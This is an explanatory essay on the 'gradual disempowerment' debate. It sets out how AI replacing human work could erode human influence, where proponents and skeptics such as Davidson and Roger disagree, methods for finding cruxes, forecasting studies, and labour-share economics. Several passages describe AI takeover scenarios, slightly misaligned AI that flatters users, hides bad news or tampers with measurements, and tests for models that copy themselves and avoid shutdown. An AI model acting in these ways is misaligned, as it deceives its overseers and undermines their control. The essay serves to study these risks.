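# Gradual disempowerment: which premises divide proponents and skeptics, and what evidence would settle them

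## What the two sides disagree about

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud introduced the term in a January 2025 paper and presented a revised version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Much of the earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk concerned one or more machines that outmanoeuvre their makers and seize control. In the process these researchers describe, companies, ministries and households hand tasks to AI one at a time because it does them better or more cheaply, and after enough such decisions people no longer control the institutions they live under.

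In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the problem potentially very important but notes disagreement about how serious it is and how it relates to older worries about AI systems with the wrong goals. Proponents regard gradual disempowerment as a serious risk in its own right. Skeptics think it is unlikely, manageable, or a new name for dangers already recognised. The two sides share more premises than these positions suggest, and they disagree partly because they use the same name for different claims.

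### The argument in steps

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's economies, states and cultures mostly deliver what people want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that every large institution has needed human work and thought to function, so it has had to keep people alive, trained and reasonably willing. A state needs citizens to pay its taxes and fill its army, as Kulveit explains in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Nobody has seen a modern society without this need, so it is hard to judge how much of people's good treatment depends on it.

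AI could remove the need for people. In the CBS News article, the chief executive of an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co., has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. But robots and software agents can now make and sell hammers faster and for less, a competitor has bought them, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. Hammer Co. must replace its workers or go out of business. An army faces the same pressure when its opponent lets AI make decisions in battle, because it will be slower if it waits for human officers.

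The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose power even if AIs never disobey or misunderstand their instructions, revolt, or collude against people. The hammer robots, for example, do what Hammer Co. bought them to do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes and consumer choice weaken too. A person without a wage may have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what that person wants. Votes lose force as machines take over the work, because officials who ignore the public then face less risk of strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders. Zvi gives this argument the most weight, but he doubts that taxation matters as much to representation as the paper implies. He thinks people's real leverage lies in their ability to rebel or stop working. On either account, citizens could keep all their formal rights and get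 much less from them.

Economies and states already reward some conduct that harms people. AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would, and without the scruples or slowness that hold people back.

The losses then reinforce one another. Suppose voters ask their government to protect human jobs. Companies that have grown richer by replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If a law to protect jobs doesn't pass, they replace more workers and have more to spend next time. Meanwhile, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to worry about the people who lost their wages, and AI-made news, entertainment and companionship affect what those people regard as normal. People usually turn to politics to repair a failing economy, or to a shift in public attitudes to repair failing politics, but here all three weaken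 together.

Kulveit and colleagues think the sequence ends in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. They call this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both extinction and any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They think extinction could follow because keeping billions of people well takes a large share of the world's resources, and by then people might have no way to claim that share.

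"Gradual" describes how the change happens and implies little about how long it takes. Zvi notes that the whole process could take only a few years and could become irreversible even sooner.

### Several claims under one name

The phrase "people lose influence" covers at least three different outcomes. An invented town shows the differences.

Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may still live well. For example, a town might live comfortably on public payments funded by AI profits but have no say in what the AI-run economy builds next. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet their basic needs or change the systems they depend on. Data centres might outbid the town for electricity and farmland, and no company or official would have to answer its complaints. In power concentration, most people lose influence but a small group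 of humans keeps it. The town may be just as helpless, but a few hundred shareholders and officials elsewhere still direct the AIs.

Absolute disempowerment and power concentration could feel the same to ordinary people. The difference matters greatly to the dispute, because under power concentration some humans can still change course if they want to, and everyone else has to get them to want to or take the power back.

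Whether disempowerment will happen therefore depends on who must lose influence and whether the loss must be permanent. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), define permanent human disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to restore it. Under this definition, disempowered people might remain alive and even prosperous. Handing decisions to AI does not meet the definition by itself, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them, or revise the arrangement through working institutions. An argument for permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose those options.

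Crossing the two distinctions gives four claims.

| | People have a realistic way to regain influence | No realistic way back remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people lose influence** | Wages collapse and governments stop listening, until a broad movement forces a change | A small group directs the AIs, and nobody else can remove it |
| **All humans lose influence** | Even owners and ministers only approve what AI systems propose, but they could still replace the systems | No human, however rich or senior, can redirect the systems |

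Kulveit and colleagues warn of all humans permanently losing influence, which is the hardest of the four claims to establish. It requires that even the most powerful people lose influence, although they have the most to lose and the best means of resisting. It also requires that no way of regaining influence remains. Evidence that ordinary workers are losing bargaining power directly supports the weaker claims but only partly supports this one. Someone can consistently expect most people to lose influence permanently and still deny that everyone will.

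Zvi distinguishes the moment when people die from the earlier moment when they no longer have a way out. If he is right that these can be years apart, daily life could seem tolerable, even pleasant, after the loss of control had become permanent. Hunger or open repression might therefore appear only after it was too late to change course.

### What "aligned AI" means here

An AI is aligned if it does what its developer or user wants. This is a modest standard, since an aligned sales agent sells what its company tells it to sell, whether or not the customer is better off.

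Proponents say that gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI is aligned in this sense, and many skeptics reply that truly aligned AI would warn its users and help them stop it. Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Proponents accept the skeptics' reply if it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, since such an AI would be unlikely to help push people aside. Their claim is about AI that faithfully serves a particular developer, firm or agency while those bodies compete with one another.

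The two sides also disagree about whom or what an AI would be aligned with. An AI that works for a ministry might serve the minister, or it might serve the ministry's budget and standing goals. Proponents tend to expect the second, in which case the minister could end up signing papers that no longer depend on the minister's judgement. Skeptics ask why a minister who saw this coming would not change the AI's instructions.

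### Who holds which position

Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as a substantial risk that deserves its own research and policies. Zvi goes further and calls it the baseline outcome for any world that avoids earlier disasters. He says humanity must first solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse ("Phase 1"). It must then keep control of the future while machines outperform people at essentially everything ("Phase 2"), and he knows of no good plan for doing this.

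Zvi also adds a premise he thinks the paper leaves unstated. He expects owners to set up more and more AI systems to act without direct human control, because such systems get better results and owners who insist on supervising will lose to those who don't. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who, as Zvi read him, assumed that humans would control every AI because they would own it.

The skeptics closest to the proponents accept most of the mechanism but expect a different outcome. One is Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also written on AI-enabled coups. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he finds that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He argues that people who own capital would keep drawing income from it, and he cannot see who would disempower the leaders of the main states and AI companies, of whom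 there may be only dozens. If alignment works, he argues, these leaders would have truthful AI advisers far more capable than themselves, which would warn them if they were about to lose everything through their rivalry, and so few parties should be able to reach a bargain. Davidson complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* never shows concretely how such a group would lose power.

Davidson takes seriously one case between hostile and fully faithful AI, in which AI is slightly but persistently misaligned. It flatters its users and plays down bad news because customers like it that way. In his attempt at the strongest version of this case, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Buyers gradually come to accept that AIs spend some resources on their own aims, and they choose products that don't trouble them with warnings. Davidson thinks this may be plausible but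 doubts that it would last, because fairly well-aligned AI could help researchers make better-aligned AI, and the flaws would shrink. Badly misaligned AI might sabotage that work, but the danger would then be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger thinks the paper makes a stronger case for power concentration than for the disempowerment of everyone. He names three conditions that would protect against everyone being disempowered: developers can keep AIs from telling serious lies and tampering with measurements, no powerful society gives AIs strong property rights before it has good reason to trust them, and no all-out global war breaks out. He agrees that if one of these conditions failed, the feedback loops in the paper would make recovery difficult. But he thinks such a failure would also be catastrophic in many other scenarios, so he would rather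 work on the conditions directly. Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, focuses on the alignment tax, which is the time, money or performance given up to make an AI system aligned. If the tax is small, he is skeptical that the rest of the scenario follows, and he worries more about people using AI to grab power.

Other skeptics reject a much earlier step in the argument. They expect that AI will never replace people widely enough to set off the later steps, either because it will spread slowly or because society will resist it. Slow diffusion would keep human work necessary for a long time, since firms often have to reorganise before a new technology becomes profitable. Resistance would deliberately preserve human work after machines could have taken over, through law or custom. Laws may require a human signature, for example, and customers, unions and professional bodies can object.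 Davidson does expect human wages to disappear, but he thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Because the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it is under way, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond. He does not say the same of coups or AI takeovers, where waiting for clear signs may leave no time to act.

### Where they already agree

Davidson praises the paper for a point about culture that proponents consider central. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear along with them. Once human labour is obsolete, ideas that are bad for people can spread without making the groups that hold them less productive. Roger also thinks society probably serves human interests partly because it relies on human labour and thought, and Davidson accepts that a state with no economic use for its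 citizens has less reason to look after them.

Proponents and this group of skeptics also broadly agree that most people could lose influence without any AI plotting to bring it about. Davidson treats the slow route to power concentration as a separate mechanism from a coup, because elites could get there by letting markets and competition run, without ever setting out to take power. Neither he nor the proponents think technical work on individual AI systems is enough. Skeptics who expect slow diffusion can accept all of this as a claim about a world that no longer needs human work, but they doubt that such a world will arrive soon or at all.

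Even if everyone made the same forecasts, they would still disagree about how much human control is worth for its own sake, which no employment statistic can settle. Kulveit and colleagues treat the transfer of decisions to AI mainly as a loss. Davidson thinks that refusing to transfer them could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more of what they want. He cares much more about whether decisions turn out as people would have wished than about whether people made them. Zvi accepts that humanity could deliberately plan for a good future that it does not control, but he thinks such a future would be very hard to achieve, and especially unlikely if humanity lost control by accident.

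Much of the remaining disagreement is about what will happen, and there it helps to look for cruxes, which are premises that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. Many disagreements are not cruxes. When Roger set out his three conditions, one of the paper's authors largely accepted two of them, honest AI and the absence of a global war, but was still worried. He pointed out that firms already manipulate people with technically true statements, so a ban on AI lies would leave much of the harm in place. He was more doubtful about the third condition, that AIs have no property rights. He agreed that the law would probably withhold these rights, but he expected AIs to end up making the decisions about capital anyway and thought this condition would be the first to fail.

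Skeptics who expect AI to spread slowly disagree with proponents mainly about how much value human work will lose. Davidson and Roger concede much on that point, and their doubts are about whether humans will keep their ownership and whether it will still give them control. Whether governments stay responsive to people they do not need matters most for those who own little. Whether people would notice the process and stop it matters to all these skeptics, because proponents could be right about everything else and still be wrong about that.

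## How to find the premises that would change minds

To find the source of their disagreement, a proponent and a skeptic have to take the premises one at a time and ask whether either of them would reach a different conclusion if that premise were false. Otherwise, they can argue for hours about lying by AIs, property rights and elections without learning which one divides them.

### From an argument to a list of cruxes

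A proponent and a skeptic should start by agreeing on an outcome and a date to forecast. "People lose influence" is too vague, because the proponent may mean everyone while the skeptic means most people. They could instead forecast this sentence: "By 2100, no human or group of humans can redirect the AI systems that run the economy and the state, and there is no realistic way to regain that power." If the proponent gives it 40% and the skeptic 4%, they disagree about the future. If the proponent's 40% was instead for most people losing influence, they may hardly disagree.

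Specifying the outcome also separates disagreements about forecasts from disagreements about how much human control is worth. Most disputes about AI risk seem to be about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that the two camps differ mainly about causes, predictions and what they mean by intelligence and control, and much less about morals. If that is also true of gradual disempowerment, evidence should be able to change people's minds.

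Next, each side lists the premises its conclusion rests on, in neutral wording, because people get defensive when a question is loaded. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper about language models that make forecasts, has the models write each crux as a neutral factual question with two contradictory answers, and people can use the same format. For example, both sides can accept the question "Will the owners of AI-run companies still be able to change what those companies do?", to which the skeptic answers yes and the proponent no. Another prompt in the paper has the model make the strongest case for a high probability and then attack every argument in it. People who try this will often find premises they had overlooked.

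Each person then supposes they are wrong about a premise and gives a new estimate for the outcome. If the estimate doesn't change, the premise is not a crux for that person, however strongly they feel about it. Some premises are cruxes for only one side. For example, Greenblatt's doubts depend partly on the alignment tax being small, so a large tax would remove a main reason for them. The two keep only the premises that would change at least one person's estimate.

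The Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree look for a premise they also disagree about and that would change either person's mind if they were wrong about it. Suppose the proponent expects everyone to lose influence because owners won't be able to steer AI-run companies, while the skeptic expects otherwise because owners will. If each would switch sides if wrong about the owners, they can investigate company boards instead of arguing about humanity's future. They may find that their disagreement about owners depends on another premise, such as whether boards will get accurate reports from their AI systems, and they can repeat the process until they reach a premise they can check.

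Double crux works best when both people's conclusions depend mainly on the same premise. Often each conclusion depends a little on several premises, or the two people have divided up the problem so differently that their lists of premises barely overlap. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and it suggests adopting the other person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. A skeptic who does this with the proponent's chain of steps will at least learn which step they think is weakest.

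### Scoring a premise

A long list of cruxes needs ranking. A simple score measures how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their estimate:

q · |P(yes) − P| + (1 − q) · |P(no) − P|

Here P is the person's current probability for the outcome, and q is the chance they give to a "yes". P(yes) and P(no) are what P would become after each answer. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each change counts, so a fall and a rise of ten points score the same.

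Suppose the proponent at 40% and the skeptic at 4% consider the same yes-or-no question. The proponent thinks both answers are equally likely and would move to 55% after a "yes" or 25% after a "no". The skeptic gives "yes" a 20% chance and would move to 12% after a "yes" or 2% after a "no". The question and all the numbers are illustrative.

The proponent's score is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 15 percentage points. The skeptic's is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 points. These scores are reliable only if each person's two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the current one, because anyone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried already. Both people's estimates meet this condition, since 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 25 = 40 and 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.

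Whether the answer would bring them closer together depends on how they measure the distance between their probabilities. They could subtract one probability from the other, or they could compare odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The proponent's 40% is odds of 2 to 3 and the skeptic's 4% is odds of 1 to 24, so the proponent's odds are 16 times as high.

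| | Now | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proponent** | 40% | 55% | 25% |
| **Skeptic** | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| **Gap in percentage points** | 36 | 43 | 23 |
| **Ratio of their odds** | 16 | about 9 | about 16.3 |

After a "yes", the gap grows from 36 points to 43, but the ratio of their odds falls from 16 to about 9. After a "no", the gap shrinks to 23 points, but the ratio rises slightly. Either way, a report that the two had "converged" would be true on only one of these measures.

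The ratio of the proponent's odds to the skeptic's shows better than the gap in percentage points whether they read the evidence alike. If both thought a "yes" was three times as likely in a world heading for disempowerment as in one that isn't, each would multiply their odds by three. They would end up at about 67% and 11%, and their odds would still differ by a factor of 16. The gap would have grown to 56 points even though they agreed on what the evidence meant. In the worked example, the ratio falls because the skeptic treats a "yes" as stronger evidence than the proponent does, multiplying the odds by about 3.3 rather than 1.8. The gap in points matters more for decisions such as how much to spend on prevention, because expected loss is proportional to the probability.

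Before the answer arrives, both people also expect the gap to close, because each expects the other to change their estimate. The proponent expects the skeptic to end up at 7% on average, and the skeptic expects the proponent to end up at 31%. So when both sides say that a question will bring them together, it is worth asking what each side would do if the answer went against it.

The score gives little weight to rare events, even those that would greatly change the skeptic's view. An event that the skeptic gives a 1% chance, but that would move them from 4% to 50%, scores under one point, well below the 3.2 points above. Such events make poor research projects because they will probably never happen, but they belong on any list of warning signs.

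### What happened when forecasters tried it

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find cruxes about AI risk with real participants. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) discussed threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved materially closer to the other's view over four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing good arguments.

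Some readers suspected that the two camps simply hadn't engaged for long enough, so the institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Eleven participants were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk and included AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in video calls where each had to summarise the other's position.

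The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that received about an hour each. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". The researchers used those numbers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

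The median skeptic's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing response to AI from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

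Differences over the near future explained little of the disagreement. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. A "yes" would have raised the median skeptic's estimate about tenfold, to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

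Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Each group's best 2030 question was whether people it already trusted (superforecasters for the skeptics, well-known alignment researchers for the concerned) would change their minds. Their top five questions otherwise had nothing in common, so settling what one group was unsure about would often not have changed the other's views.

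Part of this follows from arithmetic. Someone who estimates a probability of 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later going above 1%, because their current estimate would then have to be higher. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored questions on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than simple subtraction does. They also point out that seven years of news can provide only limited evidence about a date 77 years away, and that better questions may exist.

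The groups also reasoned differently. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The case for gradual disempowerment is such an argument. A skeptic of this kind could find each step plausible and still discount the whole argument, and would need to see some of the steps happen before changing their mind much.

The questions were worded ambiguously, which anyone using the method should avoid. "Suppose the government passes strong AI rules" can mean that only the rules change, or that the world has become one where governments pass such rules, perhaps because something frightening has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took the second meaning, so a participant who became more worried after a "yes" did not necessarily think the rules were harmful. In the disempowerment debate, a question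 about a law protecting human jobs would have the same problem, because such a law might show that the state still responds to workers or that a great many of them have lost their jobs.

### How far the results carry over

The study's outcome was much narrower than gradual disempowerment. A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. People who lived well but no longer controlled anything would not have counted. Economic questions did poorly in the study, but they may do better for disempowerment, because wages and growth could be better evidence of who holds influence than of whether humanity survives. One of the study's own results is consistent with this. The most informative question for the concerned group was a longer-term economic one, whether growth would exceed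 15% in some year before 2070, although it made almost no difference to the median skeptic.

In a question closer to gradual disempowerment, participants estimated the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. But the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A proponent and a skeptic of gradual disempowerment could likewise disagree widely about whether it will happen by 2100 while roughly agreeing on how likely it is to happen eventually.

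Displacement is still not the same as disempowerment. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent them. Davidson would call that arrangement a good outcome and Kulveit might not, so they could forecast the same year but mean different things.

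The study also asked about its questions one at a time, so it didn't measure how participants would react to several surprises together. The institute explored this separately in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), in which experts arranged questions into simplified networks where the answer to one changes the probabilities of the next. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, reports in its question series of the same name (2024) that the work ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The tree's final question was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Nearer-term questions included whether developers would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it had sought power, and whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years from 2023 to 2030.

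The premises of gradual disempowerment depend on one another, so a tree suits them better than a flat list. For example, whether governments would look after people they don't need is one of the most important questions if human work loses its value, but it hardly matters if work keeps its value, because governments will go on needing people. If a skeptic is asked about governments without being told what has happened to work, the answer will mostly reflect whether they expect work to keep its value.

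The researchers published a journal version of the collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, so track records so far give little reason to trust one group over the other about the long run. Most of the collaboration's own questions won't resolve until 2030.

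It is normal for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of the scholars had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if nobody switched sides.

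### Applying the procedure to a real exchange

In the comments under the online announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Roger and one of the paper's co-authors went through part of this procedure. They discussed Roger's three conditions: honest AI, no strong property rights for AIs, and no all-out global war.

Roger expects some AIs to deceive people, much as some companies do, but he expects laws and a kind of AI police to keep it rare. On property rights, he accepts that AI-run organizations may get the legal status of companies, provided humans own the surplus they produce. His condition about war is that leaders never come to see a conflict that could destroy humanity as a reasonable choice. He conceded that this condition might assume what he was trying to show.

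All three are cruxes for Roger, or close to it, and he asked which the proponents expected to fail first.

Two of Roger's three reasons for optimism were honest AI and the absence of global war. The co-author, who warned that his colleagues might not endorse every answer, largely agreed with Roger about both, though he thought the mere prospect of war could create harmful pressures. He said that neither was a crux for him, so Roger could be right about both without reassuring him.

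He considered the condition about AI rights the most important of the three. He expected it to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to let AIs decide and supervision would be too hard to keep up. But he also said he could picture serious disempowerment without any of the three failing completely, so even the legal question about rights, taken literally, is not a crux for him. He is worried about who really makes the decisions, so the premise should be about whether the humans who legally own AI-run companies will still be able to steer them.

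Roger answers yes. He expects owners to stay aware of what their AIs do and to be able to redirect them. The co-author replied that he has little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own firms. Even an executive who notices something harmful may be unable to stop it if every competitor is doing the same, because ending a practice across an industry is far harder than closing a department. Roger accepted the point about ignorance but not the conclusion. He noted that shareholders know little today and still receive most of the benefits, so something else would have to go wrong before they lost out too.

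In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson similarly distinguishes control from ownership. He argues that an owner can compete by letting AIs make money unsupervised, so competition gives no one a reason to hand the capital itself to the AIs. This is a reply to a proponent who expects AIs to become the legal owners, but not to the co-author, whose scenario doesn't change who legally owns the capital.

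The reworded question comes close to a double crux, because the two men give opposite answers and each relies on his answer for much of his conclusion. They did not test it, partly because they had skipped the first step. Neither set a date, and they had different outcomes in mind. Roger was asking about an outcome in which no human holds power, and he was still unsure how the co-author's mechanisms would lead there rather than to a small group of rich and powerful people. The co-author said much of his interest came from believing that gradual disempowerment makes an AI takeover more likely. Roger gave rough odds that the condition about honest AI would fail, but neither man said how far each answer would move his overall estimate, so nobody can calculate a score.

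Roger said it would help change his mind to see a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and AIs end up pursuing goals that no human endorses. He wanted it to explain how shareholders lost their spending power and why no politician won an election by promising to stop the waste. An argument could settle this crux without waiting for events, and the burden is on proponents to write the story.

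Roger also proposed testing views against the present. Another commenter had argued that people often fail to act on known dangers, citing climate change and AI companies that press ahead despite their own warnings. Roger replied that if coordination were really so hard, he would have expected the world to be less prosperous than it is. Proponents can test his view the same way by asking whether it predicts how today's owners and politicians behave when they compete.

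The table lists the main premises in the dispute. The third column shows whether people on the other side have treated each premise as a crux, not whether they believe it.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Does the other side accept it as a crux? |
|---|---|---|
| Human work will lose most of its value | Kulveit and colleagues, Zvi | Yes for skeptics who expect slow diffusion or resistance. Davidson and Roger largely grant the premise and remain skeptical. |
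| The law will not give AIs strong property rights before people can trust them | Roger | Not in this form. The co-author agrees about the law and is still worried. |
| Human owners will keep real control over what their AIs do | Roger, Davidson | Probably. The co-author disputes it directly, and much of his case depends on it. |
| Developers can prevent egregious lying by AI | Roger, and Davidson in a stronger form, since he expects truthful advisers | No. The co-author mostly agrees and thinks harm can happen without lies. |
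| No all-out global war will break out | Roger | No. The co-author agrees and is still worried. |
| Governments will neglect people they do not need | Kulveit and colleagues | Only for the claim that most people lose influence. Davidson accepts the premise but expects a few humans to keep power. |
| Leaders will see the danger and agree to stop it | Davidson | Probably. The co-author doubts that seeing a problem is enough when rivals gain from it, but he did not call this a crux. |

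## Judging how fast human work loses its value

A forecast about AI and human work can be about capability, adoption, employment or the labour share, and people often argue for one with evidence about another. In an accounting firm, for example, capability is whether AI can prepare a tax return, and adoption is whether the firm uses it for that. If the firm does, employment may fall because each accountant handles more clients, or rise because cheaper returns attract people who used to fill in their own. The firm's income goes partly to its staff and partly to its owners. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital.

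Each of the four can change without the next one changing. The firm might buy excellent software that nobody uses. It might also hire more accountants and still pay a smaller share of its income in wages, if profits grow faster than payroll.

### What each side has to show

The case for gradual disempowerment depends on where the labour share ends up. For people to lose influence because nobody needs their work, AI has to be better or cheaper than they are at nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines become competitive with people in almost all of society's functions, including decision-making and companionship. Co-author David Duvenaud made a similar assumption in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, starting his argument from the point where AI can do everything people can do for less money. The argument doesn't require this to happen quickly. If the labour share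 reached zero only in 2090, a forecast of zero by 2050 would be wrong, but the argument would be unaffected.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI can get that far because it differs from earlier machines. A calculator did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. They also give reasons why firms would keep replacing people once AI was good enough. A firm can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which so far have few equivalents for AI. And people may stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, so human ability would decline before the machines are ready. For a while, this last effect could also raise the value of human work, since the remaining accountants would be scarce and well paid if students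 abandoned accounting too early.

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but gradually. Narayanan's keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), described four stages: better models, products built on them, early use, and the reorganisation of firms, laws and training around the technology. He expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely started, even in software.

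His model for this is the electric factory. Owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator, which didn't work. It took about 40 years to develop a better approach. Because electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, owners could rearrange the whole building around an assembly line, with new ways of hiring and training workers.

The electricity comparison is about adoption, so evidence about capability does little to support or undermine it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers should not become more skeptical of their view after a new breakthrough or more sympathetic to it after a disappointing model.

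Slow adoption is only a limited problem for proponents. Narayanan lists several barriers, including unreliable AI, old computer systems, professional knowledge that models can't access, and regulation. He expects people to overcome them gradually, perhaps over a couple of decades. That would be the 2040s, which leaves half a century if the question is whether people will have lost control by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to see that far ahead, and answer "We do not know" when asked what comes after the world they describe.

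Delay can still protect people, but only if they use the extra time. Narayanan told Persuasion, an online magazine, that ordinary policies such as helping people retrain can't work if the whole change takes only a year or two.

Narayanan also expects knowledge workers to end up something like crane operators, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and a person staying in control. This claim would threaten the proponents' case however fast the change comes. As AI takes over tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test, people would spend more time deciding what is worth doing and judging whether AI has done it well. He considers the evaluation of AI very resistant to automation, and if that stays true, human work keeps its value. But he allows that keeping people ahead might become impossible in some distant future. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk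 at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he called the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously".

### Why a few human tasks can hold up pay

Economists have a more precise reason to expect human work to stay valuable for a long time. Suppose the accounting firm's work consists of two equally important tasks. AI drafts the accounts, and people check them with the client. If x is the amount of drafting and y the amount of checking, the firm's output is

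Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

At the start x and y are both 1, so output is 1 and each task earns half of the firm's income. AI then improves until x is 10, while people still do one unit of checking. Output rises only to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Output can never reach 2, however much AI drafts, unless people do more checking. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link, or a bottleneck.

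When AI becomes ten times as productive, nearly all of the income shifts to the people who do the scarce task, checking. If the firm pays for each task according to what a little more of it would add to output, a task's share of income is 0.5 × Y divided by the amount of that task. The share for checking is now 0.5 × 1.82 / 1, or 91%.

Now suppose AI learns to check accounts too, and supplies nine units of checking alongside the people's one, so that y is also 10. Output rises to 10. Checking again earns half of the income, but people do only a tenth of the checking, so their share of income is 5%. If both tasks grow to 100 and people still supply one unit, their share is 0.5%.

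| | Output | People's share of income | People's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI drafts 1 unit, people check 1** | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| **AI drafts 10 units, people check 1** | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
| **AI drafts 10 units and checks 9, people check 1** | 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| **AI drafts 100 units and checks 99, people check 1** | 100 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

All these numbers are illustrative. People earn the most just before AI learns their last task, when their income is more than three times what it was at the start. Anyone who looked at the firm then would see record pay and might conclude that AI had permanently made people more valuable. Once AI learns that task, their income falls back to its starting level while output keeps growing, which is relative disempowerment.

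In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They assume that plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another even less than it does in the example. On that assumption, if AI did half of all the work people are now paid for, with unlimited productivity, national output would rise by only 18%.

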